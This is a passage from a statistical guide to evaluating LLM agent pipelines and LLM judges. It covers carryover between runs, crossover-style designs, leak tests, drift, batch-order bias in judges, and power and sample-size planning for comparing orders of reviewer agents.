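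Froger and colleagues found that the average effect of continuing a session, rather than starting a fresh one, depends on the model. Over three sets of tasks, continuing sessions lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate by 5.9 percentage points, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed by no more than 2 points. Continuing sessions can also make a model's successes less repeatable even when its average barely changes. On the software repairs, GPT-5.4's success rate changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

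Wrong information in a memory probably does more harm than irrelevant information. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) moved the key requirements of four tasks into an agent's memory and then added irrelevant, misleading or contradictory entries. All three kinds of entry lowered the scores, the misleading and contradictory ones most. The test covered only four tasks and one model, so it can't show how large such effects usually are.

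### Two treatments in two periods

Medical researchers have long dealt with carryover in crossover trials, in which half the patients take drug A and then drug B, and the other half take them in the reverse order. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that each patient serves as their own comparison, so the trial needs at most half as many people as one with separate groups. But the first drug may still be working in the second period, which can make a placebo taken after an effective drug look effective.

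A paired swap has the same structure, with tasks in place of patients and orders in place of drugs. Let a and d be the approval rates under ABCD and DCBA from a clean start. Let p be any change between the two periods that affects all runs equally. Finally, let u be the change in the second run caused by leftovers from a run under ABCD, and v the change caused by leftovers from a run under DCBA. The expected approval rates are:

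| Tasks | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: ABCD, then DCBA | a | d + p + u |
| Group 2: DCBA, then ABCD | d | a + p + v |

The evaluator subtracts the DCBA rate from the ABCD rate in each group and averages the two results:

- group 1: a − (d + p + u) = (a − d) − p − u
- group 2: (a + p + v) − d = (a − d) + p + v
- average: (a − d) − (u − v)/2

The change between periods cancels because each order runs second on half the tasks. Carryover cancels only if it is the same for both orders. Otherwise, it biases the estimate by half the difference between the two carryover effects, and adding tasks does not reduce that bias. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) obtains the same bias from a model that Grizzle proposed in 1965.

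Suppose the reviewer pipeline approves 60% of requests in either order. Suppose also that a run under ABCD saves a long security note that lowers the next run's approval rate by 10 points, while a run under DCBA saves nothing. Then u is −10 and v is 0, so the experiment shows ABCD 5 points ahead of DCBA, although their true approval rates are equal.

### Why testing for carryover first misleads

Under Grizzle's model, carryover can be checked by comparing the two groups' totals over both periods. The expected totals are a + d + p + u in group 1 and a + d + p + v in group 2, so they differ by u − v. For many years, researchers tested whether this difference was significant. They used both periods if it wasn't and only the first if it was, because no earlier treatment can interfere in the first period and the expected difference there is a − d.

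Freeman showed in 1989 that the confidence intervals from this two-stage procedure can contain the true value far less often than they should. The table illustrates why with an example of 200 requests, 100 in each group, where differences between requests account for half of the variation in single decisions. It gives the approximate chance of finding a significant difference between the orders when there is none.

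| Analysis | No carryover | Carryover of 10 points from ABCD only |
|---|---|---|
| Always use both periods | 5% | 30% |
| Test for carryover, then choose | 7% | 29% |
| Always use the first period | 5% | 5% |

Testing for carryover first hardly helps when carryover is present, because the test has low power. It compares different requests in the two groups, so its standard error is about 12 points and it detects a carryover of 10 points only 13% of the time. In the other 87% of experiments, the evaluator uses the biased estimate.

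Testing for carryover first also does harm when there is none. If group 1 gets more of the easy requests by chance, its approval rate will be higher in both periods. The high sum of its two rates then looks like carryover, and its high first-period rate looks like an order effect. The evaluator therefore switches to analyzing only the first period in just those experiments where chance has distorted it. When the carryover test is significant by chance, the first-period analysis finds a nonexistent order effect a little over half the time.

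According to Kabaila and Giri, statisticians now widely accept Freeman's verdict that the two-stage procedure is "too potentially misleading to be of practical use". But Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, warns that researchers still use it, and the analysis plan in *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* includes it.

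### Resetting the pipeline

Doctors can't return a patient to the state before the first drug. An evaluator usually can do this with a pipeline, so it is better to prevent carryover than to estimate it afterwards. A reset could work as follows:

1. List everything that can outlast a run, including conversations, memory stores, files, databases, saved tool results and records at outside services.
2. Save a copy of the starting state.
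3. Start each run in a new isolated environment made from that copy, with an empty conversation.
4. Before the first agent starts, check automatically that the files and databases match the copy, and stop if they don't.
5. After the run, save the logs where no agent can read them and delete the environment.
6. If a run crashes for technical reasons, discard whatever it left and start again from the copy.

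Version history is easy to overlook because restoring a project's files doesn't necessarily remove it. Froger and colleagues blocked internet access and cleaned this history before every software repair. Simultaneous runs also need separate environments, or one can change a file while another is reading it.

When a reset is impossible, the evaluator should rely on first-period data. This amounts to a split-ballot test, so anyone who knows about the problem in advance can run each task once and spend the money saved on more tasks. Kabaila and Giri compared separate groups with a crossover trial for large samples in which carryover was possible but uncertain. With the same number of measurements and a limit on the width of the confidence interval, separate groups were better unless the variance between subjects was more than about 11.6 times the variance within them.

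First-period data are also more prone to carryover in agent evaluations than in drug trials. A note from one task can reach every later task that uses the same memory, whereas one patient's drug doesn't enter another patient's body. The first run of a task is therefore free of carryover from other tasks only if the task has its own copy of the memory.

### Finding leaks

A reset can fail without any visible error, so it needs a test. The simplest test is to plant a harmless, unique phrase, such as the invented project name "Heron-4471", in one run's request, in one of its files and in a tool result. The evaluator then gives the next run an unrelated request and searches for the phrase in everything that run's agents received, wrote or saved. Searching only the final decision would miss a note that an agent read but did not repeat.

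This check is worth running once with the reset switched off. If the pipeline has a memory and the phrase still doesn't turn up, the evaluator is probably searching in the wrong places.

A marker can't reveal every leak. A memory that stores summaries might drop "Heron-4471" but keep the fact that security objected to the last purchase. To find such leaks, the evaluator can run the same task after different earlier tasks. For example, each of 100 requests could follow an easy approval in one run and a rejection on security grounds in another, always with the reviewers in the order ABCD. If the reset works, the two approval rates should differ only by chance, which McNemar's test can check. Leaks are easier to detect when the earlier tasks are very different from each other.

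A leak may change how much work an agent does without changing its success rate. In Froger and colleagues' continuing sessions, all three models wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens than in fresh ones, including the two whose average success barely changed. On the smartphone tasks, the drop began with the second task. An evaluator should therefore compare tokens and tool calls, as well as decisions, after each predecessor.

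### Drift over time

Drift can look like an order effect even when the reset between runs is perfect. If the evaluator runs all 200 requests under ABCD on Monday and under DCBA on Tuesday, and an overnight model update raises approvals by 5 points in any order, the results will show a 5-point difference between the orders that the update caused. A paired analysis will make the false order effect look more convincing because it estimates the difference more precisely.

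Fixing the model version helps where the provider allows it. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, recorded the versions behind the model names used in a study of judges, but Anthropic's interface listed no dated version for some models, so a later experiment using the same name could reach a different model. The computing environment can also change. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic had not measured this effect, but it did find a 6-percentage-point gap between the most and least generous limits on computing resources in one coding test.

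The remedy, as in a split-ballot test, is to mix the orders over time. For a paired swap, the two runs of a task should also take place close together. With more than two orders, the evaluator can divide the experiment into blocks, include every order equally often in each block, and shuffle the runs within it. Spreading the blocks over several days averages out daily variation. To check for drift, the evaluator can run a few fixed tasks in the same order in every block.

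In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) first studied judges by calling the models on a fixed schedule, so drift or carryover could have explained the results. They repeated the study with a schedule that balanced the time of each call and the type of call just before it. Before calling any judge in their main study, they set a randomized schedule with 12 time blocks.

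Random scheduling also reduces the bias from leaks. In the crossover trial, every second run follows a run under the other order, so leftovers from ABCD always affect DCBA. Choosing each run's order independently at random makes leftovers affect both orders equally often, so they cancel out of the difference in approval rates if they shift both rates by the same amount. They would still affect the approval rates themselves.

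### When a judge sees many items in one context

Evaluators often deliberately allow carryover by having an LLM judge grade many items in one conversation or prompt. This saves money because the judge reads the instructions only once, but earlier items and verdicts remain in its context.

Temkit tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgments about code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The most common of ten answers changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since the majority flips easily when ten answers are nearly evenly split. Answers shifted most on items where a model was unsure, and 5 earlier items had about as much effect as 50. It is unclear whether models moved toward their earlier verdicts or away from them, because Temkit's definition of the bias score contradicts its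 description of the results.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small models grade 2,000 items in batches of 25, then grade them again after shuffling them into new batches. For harmful comments and short student answers, 11% to 22% of decisions changed. This was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than in controls that made trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On an easier task, judging star ratings from reviews, the five small models changed 2.9% to 3.9%.

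Most of the variation came from an item's slot and the order of the other items, and less from which items shared the prompt. Even so, reordering each batch nine times and taking a majority vote left 52% to 60% of the changes, partly because a small change in score can flip the decision on an item near the borderline. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a source that contributes 1% of the variance in the judge's underlying scores can flip 4.5% of decisions.

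In 8.4% to 17.8% of cases, a majority vote over 15 random batches still disagreed with the verdict the item received alone, so the changes were more than random scatter around that verdict. Averaging over more orders therefore doesn't necessarily recover it. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it didn't reveal these differences.

Grading several criteria together can cause similar problems. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), this lowered accuracy and agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight settings. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt. The server can avoid most of the extra computation by storing and reusing its calculations for the shared instructions.

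### How one verdict affects the next

Li and Ding (2026) modeled this kind of carryover in detail in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Every batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one after another. All three judges received the same 200 orders, and each gave 6,000 verdicts.

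Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came directly after a rejection but only 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. The difference of 6.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 8.9. Part of it requires no memory at all. Once a good proposal has had its turn, the remaining 29 are slightly worse on average, which alone could produce a gap of up to 3.4 points. A statistical model that includes each proposal's quality avoids this problem:

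log-odds of acceptance = quality + β × (previous one accepted) + γ × (first in the batch) + batch effect

- Quality is a fixed number for each proposal, which the model estimates from all 200 batches.
- β is the effect of the previous verdict. Its multiplier is 1 after an acceptance and 0 otherwise, so a negative β means that an acceptance makes the next one less likely.
- γ applies only to the first proposal, which has no predecessor. It compares that slot with a slot after a rejection.
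- The batch effect is a random number, the same for all 30 proposals in a batch, because a judge may be stricter in one batch than in another.

For judges with a longer memory, Li and Ding add separate βs for the verdicts two and three places back. The table gives each estimate as the factor by which the odds of acceptance change.

| Judge | Earlier verdicts in the model | Odds after an acceptance | Odds in the first slot | Overall acceptance rate |
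|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | × 0.59 | × 0.59 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 | Lower | Borderline effect | 67.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | × 0.35 | × 6.5 | 56.7% |

Under this model, a proposal that Gemini would accept 73% of the time after a rejection has a 61% chance after an acceptance. This 12-point drop is larger than the raw gap because the raw figures mix in proposals that Gemini almost always accepts or rejects. Some batches are also stricter than others, which makes neighboring verdicts more alike and shrinks the raw gap further.

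Claude's large first-slot effect also lowers acceptance in the second slot. In Li and Ding's simulation of six equally good proposals, the Claude-based version of the model accepted the first 91% of the time and the second only 42%. From the third slot on, the rate stayed between 51% and 54%. The Gemini-based version's rate varied little, at 66% in the first slot and 69% to 70% afterwards.

To check the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches and compared the frequencies of acceptances and rejections up to three places apart with the model's predictions. Of the 36 frequencies, 34 fell within the 95% prediction intervals. This is good evidence that the model describes these three judges on these proposals. The check doesn't show why an acceptance lowers the next proposal's chances, and other judges or tasks may need different terms.

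### Rankings and group comparisons

Carryover has a limited effect when the aim is to find the best item. If every proposal has an equal chance of each slot, the judge's biases affect all proposals in much the same way, so the best one will usually have the highest acceptance rate after enough batches. Li and Ding tested whether Williams squares, which balance slots and direct neighbors, find the best proposal more often than random shuffles do. For each setting, they ran 10,000 simulations of six proposals, one slightly better than the rest. The table gives the share of simulations in which the best proposal had the highest acceptance rate.

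| Simulated judge | Batches | Random shuffles | Williams squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Gemini | 6 | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Based on Gemini | 12 | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| Based on Gemini | 18 | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Based on Claude | 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| Based on Claude | 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Based on Claude | 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% |

Williams squares helped only with the judge that strongly favored the first slot, and by about 3 points at most. The gain will usually be smaller in batches with more proposals, because the first slot is a smaller part of them. Fitting the model to randomly shuffled batches worked about as well, because the model already accounts for the first slot and the previous verdict.

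Comparing two groups of items is riskier. Li and Ding define a group's quality as the average of its members' log-odds, whereas evaluators usually average acceptance rates. These averages can disagree, as in this invented example with two proposals in each group:

| Group | Odds of acceptance | Acceptance rates | Average log-odds | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 to 4 and 1 to 4 | 20% and 20% | −1.39 | 20% |
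| Y | 1 to 1 and 1 to 16 | 50% and 5.9% | −1.39 | 27.9% |

Compared with group X, group Y's better proposal has four times the odds of acceptance and its worse one has a quarter of the odds, so the two changes cancel in log-odds. The acceptance rates still shift unequally, with the better proposal gaining 30 points and the worse one losing only 14, because both start at 20% and have much more room to rise than to fall.

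More data makes the mistake more convincing. If the verdicts are independent, the 7.9-point gap between the groups has a standard error of about 7.2 points after 30 batches, so it could easily be due to chance. After 300 batches, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the same gap is highly significant.

Li and Ding simulated this with two groups of 15 proposals that had the same average log-odds but very different spreads. Averaging acceptance rates gave a false significant difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. With a simulated judge based on Claude's three-verdict memory, these rates were 26.0% and 70.5%. The standard test based on their model had a false positive rate between 3.8% and 5.5% in the main simulation, close to the intended 5%. Williams squares reduce chance variation but not this bias.

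The two averages would still disagree if the judge saw every proposal in a separate conversation, so carryover isn't the root cause either. Whether the difference counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Group Y in the example does get more acceptances, so the plain average is right for predicting how many requests a pipeline will approve, but wrong for deciding which group is better on average if the evaluator treats the log-odds as a measure of quality.

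Li and Ding also compared two methods for finding related terms in statistics papers. The three judges rated 30 pairs of terms, 15 from each method, in 160 batches. An earlier human assessment had favored one method. Plain averages agreed with it for GPT-5.4-mini, were inconclusive for Claude and significantly favored the other method for Gemini. The statistical model's estimates agreed with the human assessment for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude and were inconclusive for Gemini.

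This is weaker support for the model than it first appears. The human assessment came from the paper that introduced the favored method, and Li was that paper's lead author. Also, Gemini gave the same verdict in every batch for 60% of the pairs. Unanimous verdicts show only that a pair's log-odds are very high or very low, so the model needs an additional assumption to estimate them. An evaluator who finds many unanimous verdicts should check whether the conclusion changes under a different assumption.

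## How many tasks, orders and repeats to run

A balanced design with clean resets can still be too small to detect a real effect. Suppose a new order of the four reviewers raises the share of correct decisions by 3 percentage points. An evaluator compares it with the present order in a paired swap on 200 tasks, about 20% of which change outcome between the two runs. The standard error is about 3.2 points, so an observed difference must be at least 6.2 points to be significant, which happens in about 16% of such experiments. The other 84% miss the effect, and the significant results overstate it by a factor of at least two. Card and colleagues documented both problems in language-model research in 2020, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites their work in advising evaluators to analyse power before running anything.

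### The smallest difference worth detecting

Power is the chance that an experiment finds a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means they accept a 20% risk of missing a difference of that size and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

The smallest difference worth detecting should depend on the decision at stake. Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests a year, each wrong decision costs $50 to fix, and introducing a new order costs $25,000. A gain of 5 percentage points would prevent 500 wrong decisions a year and pay for the change in that time, so the company has little reason to detect anything smaller. If a wrong approval could expose customer data, even 1 percentage point might matter. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*,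 likewise advises setting the threshold before the analysis, at the smallest improvement that would justify preferring one system.

The difference seen in a small pilot is a poor basis for choosing sample size, because it may be far too large or too small by chance. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, used its pilots to estimate variability but based its sample size on a 10-point effect chosen in advance. With 110 tasks and two repeats, it had 91% power to detect that effect on both main measures, but only 29% for a 5-point effect. These figures were calculated before the experiment, so it was already clear that an effect that small would probably be missed.

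### Sample sizes for comparing two orders

For a split-ballot test, the number of tasks depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂, and the difference between them, δ. The values 1.960 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power:

tasks per order = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

To tell 70% from 65%, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,374, tasks per order. Two orders therefore require 2,748 tasks, each run once.

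For a paired swap, the number depends mainly on the discordant share, ψ, which is the flip rate for success between the two orders. Connor published this formula for McNemar's test in 1987, and Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* gives code for it:

tasks = (1.960 × √ψ + 0.842 × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

With a discordant share of 20%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 626 tasks, or 1,252 runs. The next table shows how the advantage over the split-ballot test shrinks as the discordant share rises.

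| Discordant share | Tasks | Runs | Runs as a share of the split-ballot test's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 155 | 310 | 11% |
| 10% | 312 | 624 | 23% |
| 20% | 626 | 1,252 | 46% |
| 30% | 940 | 1,880 | 68% |
| 44% | 1,380 | 2,760 | 100% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits for success rates of 70% and 65%, using the range given in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022). At 5%, every change goes in the same direction. At 44%, a task's outcome under one order doesn't help predict its outcome under the other, so pairing saves no runs, although it still halves the number of tasks.

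Detecting small differences takes many tasks in either design. Halving the difference from 5 points to 2.5 roughly quadruples the number needed, to about 2,500 tasks at a discordant share of 20%. The choice of test matters less. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact version, which treats the changes as coin tosses, has considerably less power than the approximate one assumed here. A variant called mid-p needs at most about three more pairs than the approximate test.

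Much current practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written when most evaluations of language models reported scores without any measure of uncertainty. Miller treated the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population, so standard statistical methods applied. He recommended standard errors, paired comparisons and power calculations. In one of his examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

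### Why repeats of one task are not independent

Running 100 tasks five times each gives 500 results but not the information of 500 tasks. If a request is hard, all five runs will probably fail. Treating the runs as independent makes the result look more certain than it is, by a factor that depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike runs of the same task are:

true variance / apparent variance = 1 + (R − 1) × ρ

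With five runs per task (R = 5) and ρ = 0.76, the true variance is about four times the variance calculated by treating the runs as independent, so the confidence interval should be about twice as wide. In this case, 500 runs give about as much information as 124 independent ones.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this on 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. The median ρ was 0.74, and intervals that pooled all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

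The same pooled intervals were about twice as wide as needed for estimating how well a model does on exactly those 99 problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Only variation between runs contributes to uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that an agent's score on 500 fixed coding tasks often had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between identical runs. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents would take about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference would take about 36. A company that wants to know how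 its pipeline will handle next year's requests needs generalized accuracy, and repeating the same tasks can't substitute for testing new ones.

Results on different tasks can be dependent too. Ten requests written from one template may succeed or fail together. Miller found that allowing for this dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem in their debate experiment. They based their tests on 40 averages, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark, but all ten model pairs answered the same questions, so they also fitted a statistical model that allowed for shared benchmarks and model pairs.

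### Buying tasks, orders or repeats

An evaluator with a fixed budget can spend it on more tasks, more orders per task or more runs of each order. With N tasks, L randomly drawn orders per task and R runs of each order, the variance of the average score is:

variance = V_task / N + V_order / (N × L) + V_run / (N × L × R)

V_task is the variation in average chance of success between tasks. V_order is the variation between orders within a task, and V_run is the random variation between identical runs.

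A pilot can estimate all three variances. In a made-up example, suppose the reviewer pipeline decides correctly 70% of the time, two runs under the same order disagree on 10% of tasks, and two runs under different orders disagree on 20%. V_run is half the same-order disagreement rate, or 0.05. V_order is half the difference between the two disagreement rates, also 0.05. The total variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so V_task is 0.21 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.11.

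If tasks are free, the best use of 1,200 runs is to run 1,200 tasks once each, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points. But tasks are rarely free, because someone has to write each request and establish the correct decision. The next table compares plans that each cost about $14,000, assuming $40 per task and $1.68 per run (the Cloudflare figure used earlier).

| Plan for each task | Tasks | Runs | Standard error |
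|---|---|---|---|
| One order, one run | 336 | 336 | 2.5 points |
| One order, four runs | 300 | 1,200 | 2.4 points |
| Four orders, one run each | 300 | 1,200 | 2.1 points |
| Twelve orders, one run each | 233 | 2,796 | 2.3 points |

Four new orders do better than four repeats for the same money because a repeat averages out only V_run, while a new order averages out V_order as well. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of repeats, which also works for orders if V_order is added to V_run:

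best number of orders = √((V_order + V_run) / V_task × cost of a task / cost of a run)

Here it gives √(0.10 / 0.11 × 40 / 1.68), or 4.7, so the four orders of a Williams square are close to the best choice. The number doesn't need to be exact because precision changes slowly near the optimum. In Zhou and colleagues' data, using five repeats when 16 would have been best widened the interval by only 1.3%.

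The variance formula assumes that each task gets its own random orders. If every task uses the same few orders, their average may differ from the average over all orders, and adding tasks won't correct the difference. For example, version 1 of the invented pipeline scores 80% with security first and 72.5% over all orders. If we tested it only under ABCD, its confidence interval would be roughly 69% to 91% with 50 tasks and 79% to 81% with 5,000. The second interval is narrower but excludes the average over all orders.

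Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. He compared intervals based on one judge and one prompt with the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 chatbot comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 comparisons. His framework can treat order as another such choice.

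Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to matter, then calculating what each addition would gain. On a safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These proportions depend on the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, describes two sets of questions, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, on which models averaged about 83%. Answers to the same question were more consistent in the table set, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeats would therefore help more with the fallacy set, and new questions would help more with the table set.

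### When repeats are worth more

Repeats are more valuable when the aim is to compare two orders, because a paired swap already removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. Miller's formula for the number of tasks makes this visible:

tasks = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (ω² + σ₁²/R + σ₂²/R) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks in the true difference between the two orders, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the run-to-run variances under each order. In the pilot, both run-to-run variances are 0.05. Subtracting the square of the 5-point difference (0.05² = 0.0025) from the excess disagreement of 0.10 gives an ω² of 0.0975.

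| Runs per order | Tasks | Total runs | Cost of runs | Cost including tasks at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 621 | 1,242 | $2,087 | $26,927 |
| 2 | 464 | 1,856 | $3,118 | $21,678 |
| 4 | 385 | 3,080 | $5,174 | $20,574 |
| 10 | 338 | 6,760 | $11,357 | $24,877 |

An evaluator with plenty of existing tasks should run each order once. If every task costs $40, running each order four times instead of once reduces the total cost by almost a quarter. For single runs, the formula gives 621 tasks instead of the 626 from Connor's formula because it uses the variance for a real 5-point difference throughout the calculation. Connor's formula sets the significance threshold with the slightly larger variance that applies when there is no difference.

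This also explains why two recent studies seem to disagree about repeats. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around a typical model's score by only 14%, because all five attempts gave the same result on about 80% of the problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, chance variation between answers to the same question usually outweighs variation between questions. On a test of 164 programming questions, a difference between two typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeats, 8 points with either, and 2 to 4 points with both. Zhou and colleagues studied single scores, while Wang studied differences between similar models, which tend to do badly on the same questions. Two orders of one pipeline are even more alike, so Wang's result is probably the better guide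 to a paired swap.

Repeats can't remove real variation in the effect. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested whether models could improve the software around them, in 27 independent series of revisions. The experiment could detect an average improvement as small as about 6.4 points on its scale. Unlimited repeats would have lowered that minimum only to about 5.9, and running each version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more.

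### Showing that order makes little difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that order is harmless. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, eight succeed only under ABCD and four only under DCBA. The difference of 4 percentage points is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 11 points. The data are compatible with both no effect and an effect twice the size the company cares about.

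To show that order makes little difference, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. This reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and then checking whether the data rule that out in both directions. In practice, the two orders count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. For 80% power when the true difference is zero:

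tasks = (1.645 + 1.282)² × ψ / margin²

A margin of 3 points and a discordant share of 10% require about 952 tasks, or 1,904 runs. A discordant share of 20% requires twice as many. If 52 of the 952 tasks succeed only under ABCD and 43 only under DCBA, the difference is 0.9 points with a 90% interval of −0.7 to 2.6, so the orders are equivalent within the 3-point margin.

The calculation underestimates the number of tasks needed if a small difference exists. With a true difference of 1 point, 952 tasks give only about 61% power. The evaluator must also set the equivalence margin beforehand, since a wide enough margin makes almost any result look equivalent.

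A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. With 5,000 tasks and a discordant share of 10%, an observed difference of 1 point is significant, but its 90% interval of 0.3 to 1.7 points is well inside the 3-point margin. Equivalence also concerns only the average difference. In the example with 952 tasks, 95 still changed outcome between the orders.

### Rare flips

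Some flips are rare but serious, such as when a change of order makes the pipeline approve a tool with a known security hole. If a fraction f of tasks flip, the chance of seeing at least one flip in n tasks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing one requires about 3/f tasks (299 for a flip rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%). An evaluator who sees no flips in 200 tasks can conclude only that the flip rate is probably below 1.5%.

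These figures assume that the experiment includes the harmful order. Suppose 1% of tasks flip, each under just one of the 24 orders. Testing four random orders per task would catch a given flip one time in six, so the evaluator would need about 1,800 tasks instead of 299. Both designs take about 7,200 runs, but running all 24 orders requires preparing fewer tasks.

Chance variation makes rare flips harder to recognise. If 10% of answers change between identical runs, a single flip is weak evidence of an order effect, and the evaluator has to rerun the task. Distinguishing a 95% chance of approval from a 75% chance on one task takes about 47 runs under each order, so it makes sense to reserve repeats for the few flips that would do real damage.

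### Many comparisons among orders

Comparing every pair of orders can produce many false positives. The 24 orders of four reviewers form 276 pairs, so if order had no effect, about 14 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The table gives the number of tasks needed to detect a 5-point difference in any one comparison, assuming a discordant share of 20%.

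| Comparisons | Tasks | Orders | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alternative with the present order | 626 | 2 | 1,252 |
| Three alternatives with the present order | 835 | 4 | 3,340 |
| All 23 alternatives with the present order | 1,218 | 24 | 29,232 |
| All 276 pairs | 1,678 | 24 | 40,272 |

Correcting for 276 comparisons requires less than three times as many tasks as making one comparison. Most of the extra runs come from testing so many orders on every task. An evaluator can avoid them by using a smaller experiment to choose which order to test fully.

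### Pilot, screen and confirm

For the reviewer pipeline, a staged plan could look like this:

| Stage | Tasks | Runs per task | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 | 2 orders, twice each | 200 | Find technical faults and estimate the variances |
| Screen | 200 | 4 orders from a relabelled Williams square | 800 | Choose one promising order |
| Confirm | 631 new ones | Present order and promising order | 1,262 | Decide whether to switch |

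The 2,262 runs would cost about $3,800, compared with $49,000 for testing all 23 alternatives fully, but the screen can miss the best order. Its estimate of how much better the pipeline does with security first than with security later would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is precise enough to detect only a large effect. The confirmation needs new tasks because part of the winning order's lead in the screen is probably luck.

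The pilot is also imprecise. With 50 tasks, a true discordant share of 20% can easily look like 10% or 30%, which would imply anything from 312 to 940 tasks. Stark and colleagues describe a remedy from medical testing, in which researchers start with the smallest number of cases that could be enough, here 155, and then recalculate the total from the discordant share seen so far. Their simulations found no increase in false positives, as long as the researchers stay blind to which test is doing better. To keep them blind in a paired swap, the software can report how many tasks changed outcome without revealing in which direction.

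Checking the actual result early is different. An evaluator who tests for significance at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, will find a nonexistent effect about 14% of the time. A rule that O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979 keeps the overall rate at 5%. With one early check halfway through, it works as follows:

1. After 316 tasks, stop and accept the difference if the p-value is below 0.005.
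2. Otherwise, run the remaining 315 tasks and accept the difference if the p-value over all 631 is below 0.048.

The early check raises the number of tasks required only from 626 to 631. The experiment stops halfway about 21% of the time if the true difference is 5 points, and about 89% of the time if it is 10 points. Evaluators who want to check more often can use confidence sequences, which are wider than ordinary confidence intervals but remain valid however many times someone checks them.

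An early check is fair only if the tasks run so far resemble the whole set. Huang replayed the published results of several agent benchmarks to find how many tasks would have been enough to support the final ranking of two systems. A partial run counted as sufficient if it included every group of tasks roughly in proportion, produced few wrong decisions and left at most a quarter of comparisons unresolved. On one benchmark, 15% of the tasks were enough, while another required 90%. On a third, even 95% was too few, mainly because too many comparisons remained unresolved. The reviewer experiment should therefore mix routine and contested requests evenly from the start.

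The plan should also state what happens if the confirmation shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Huang treats "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and in that case the company can keep its present order without claiming that the two orders are equally good. Adding tasks until the p-value falls below 0.048 would bring back the false positives that the stopping rule prevents.

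## Analysing the results and reporting them

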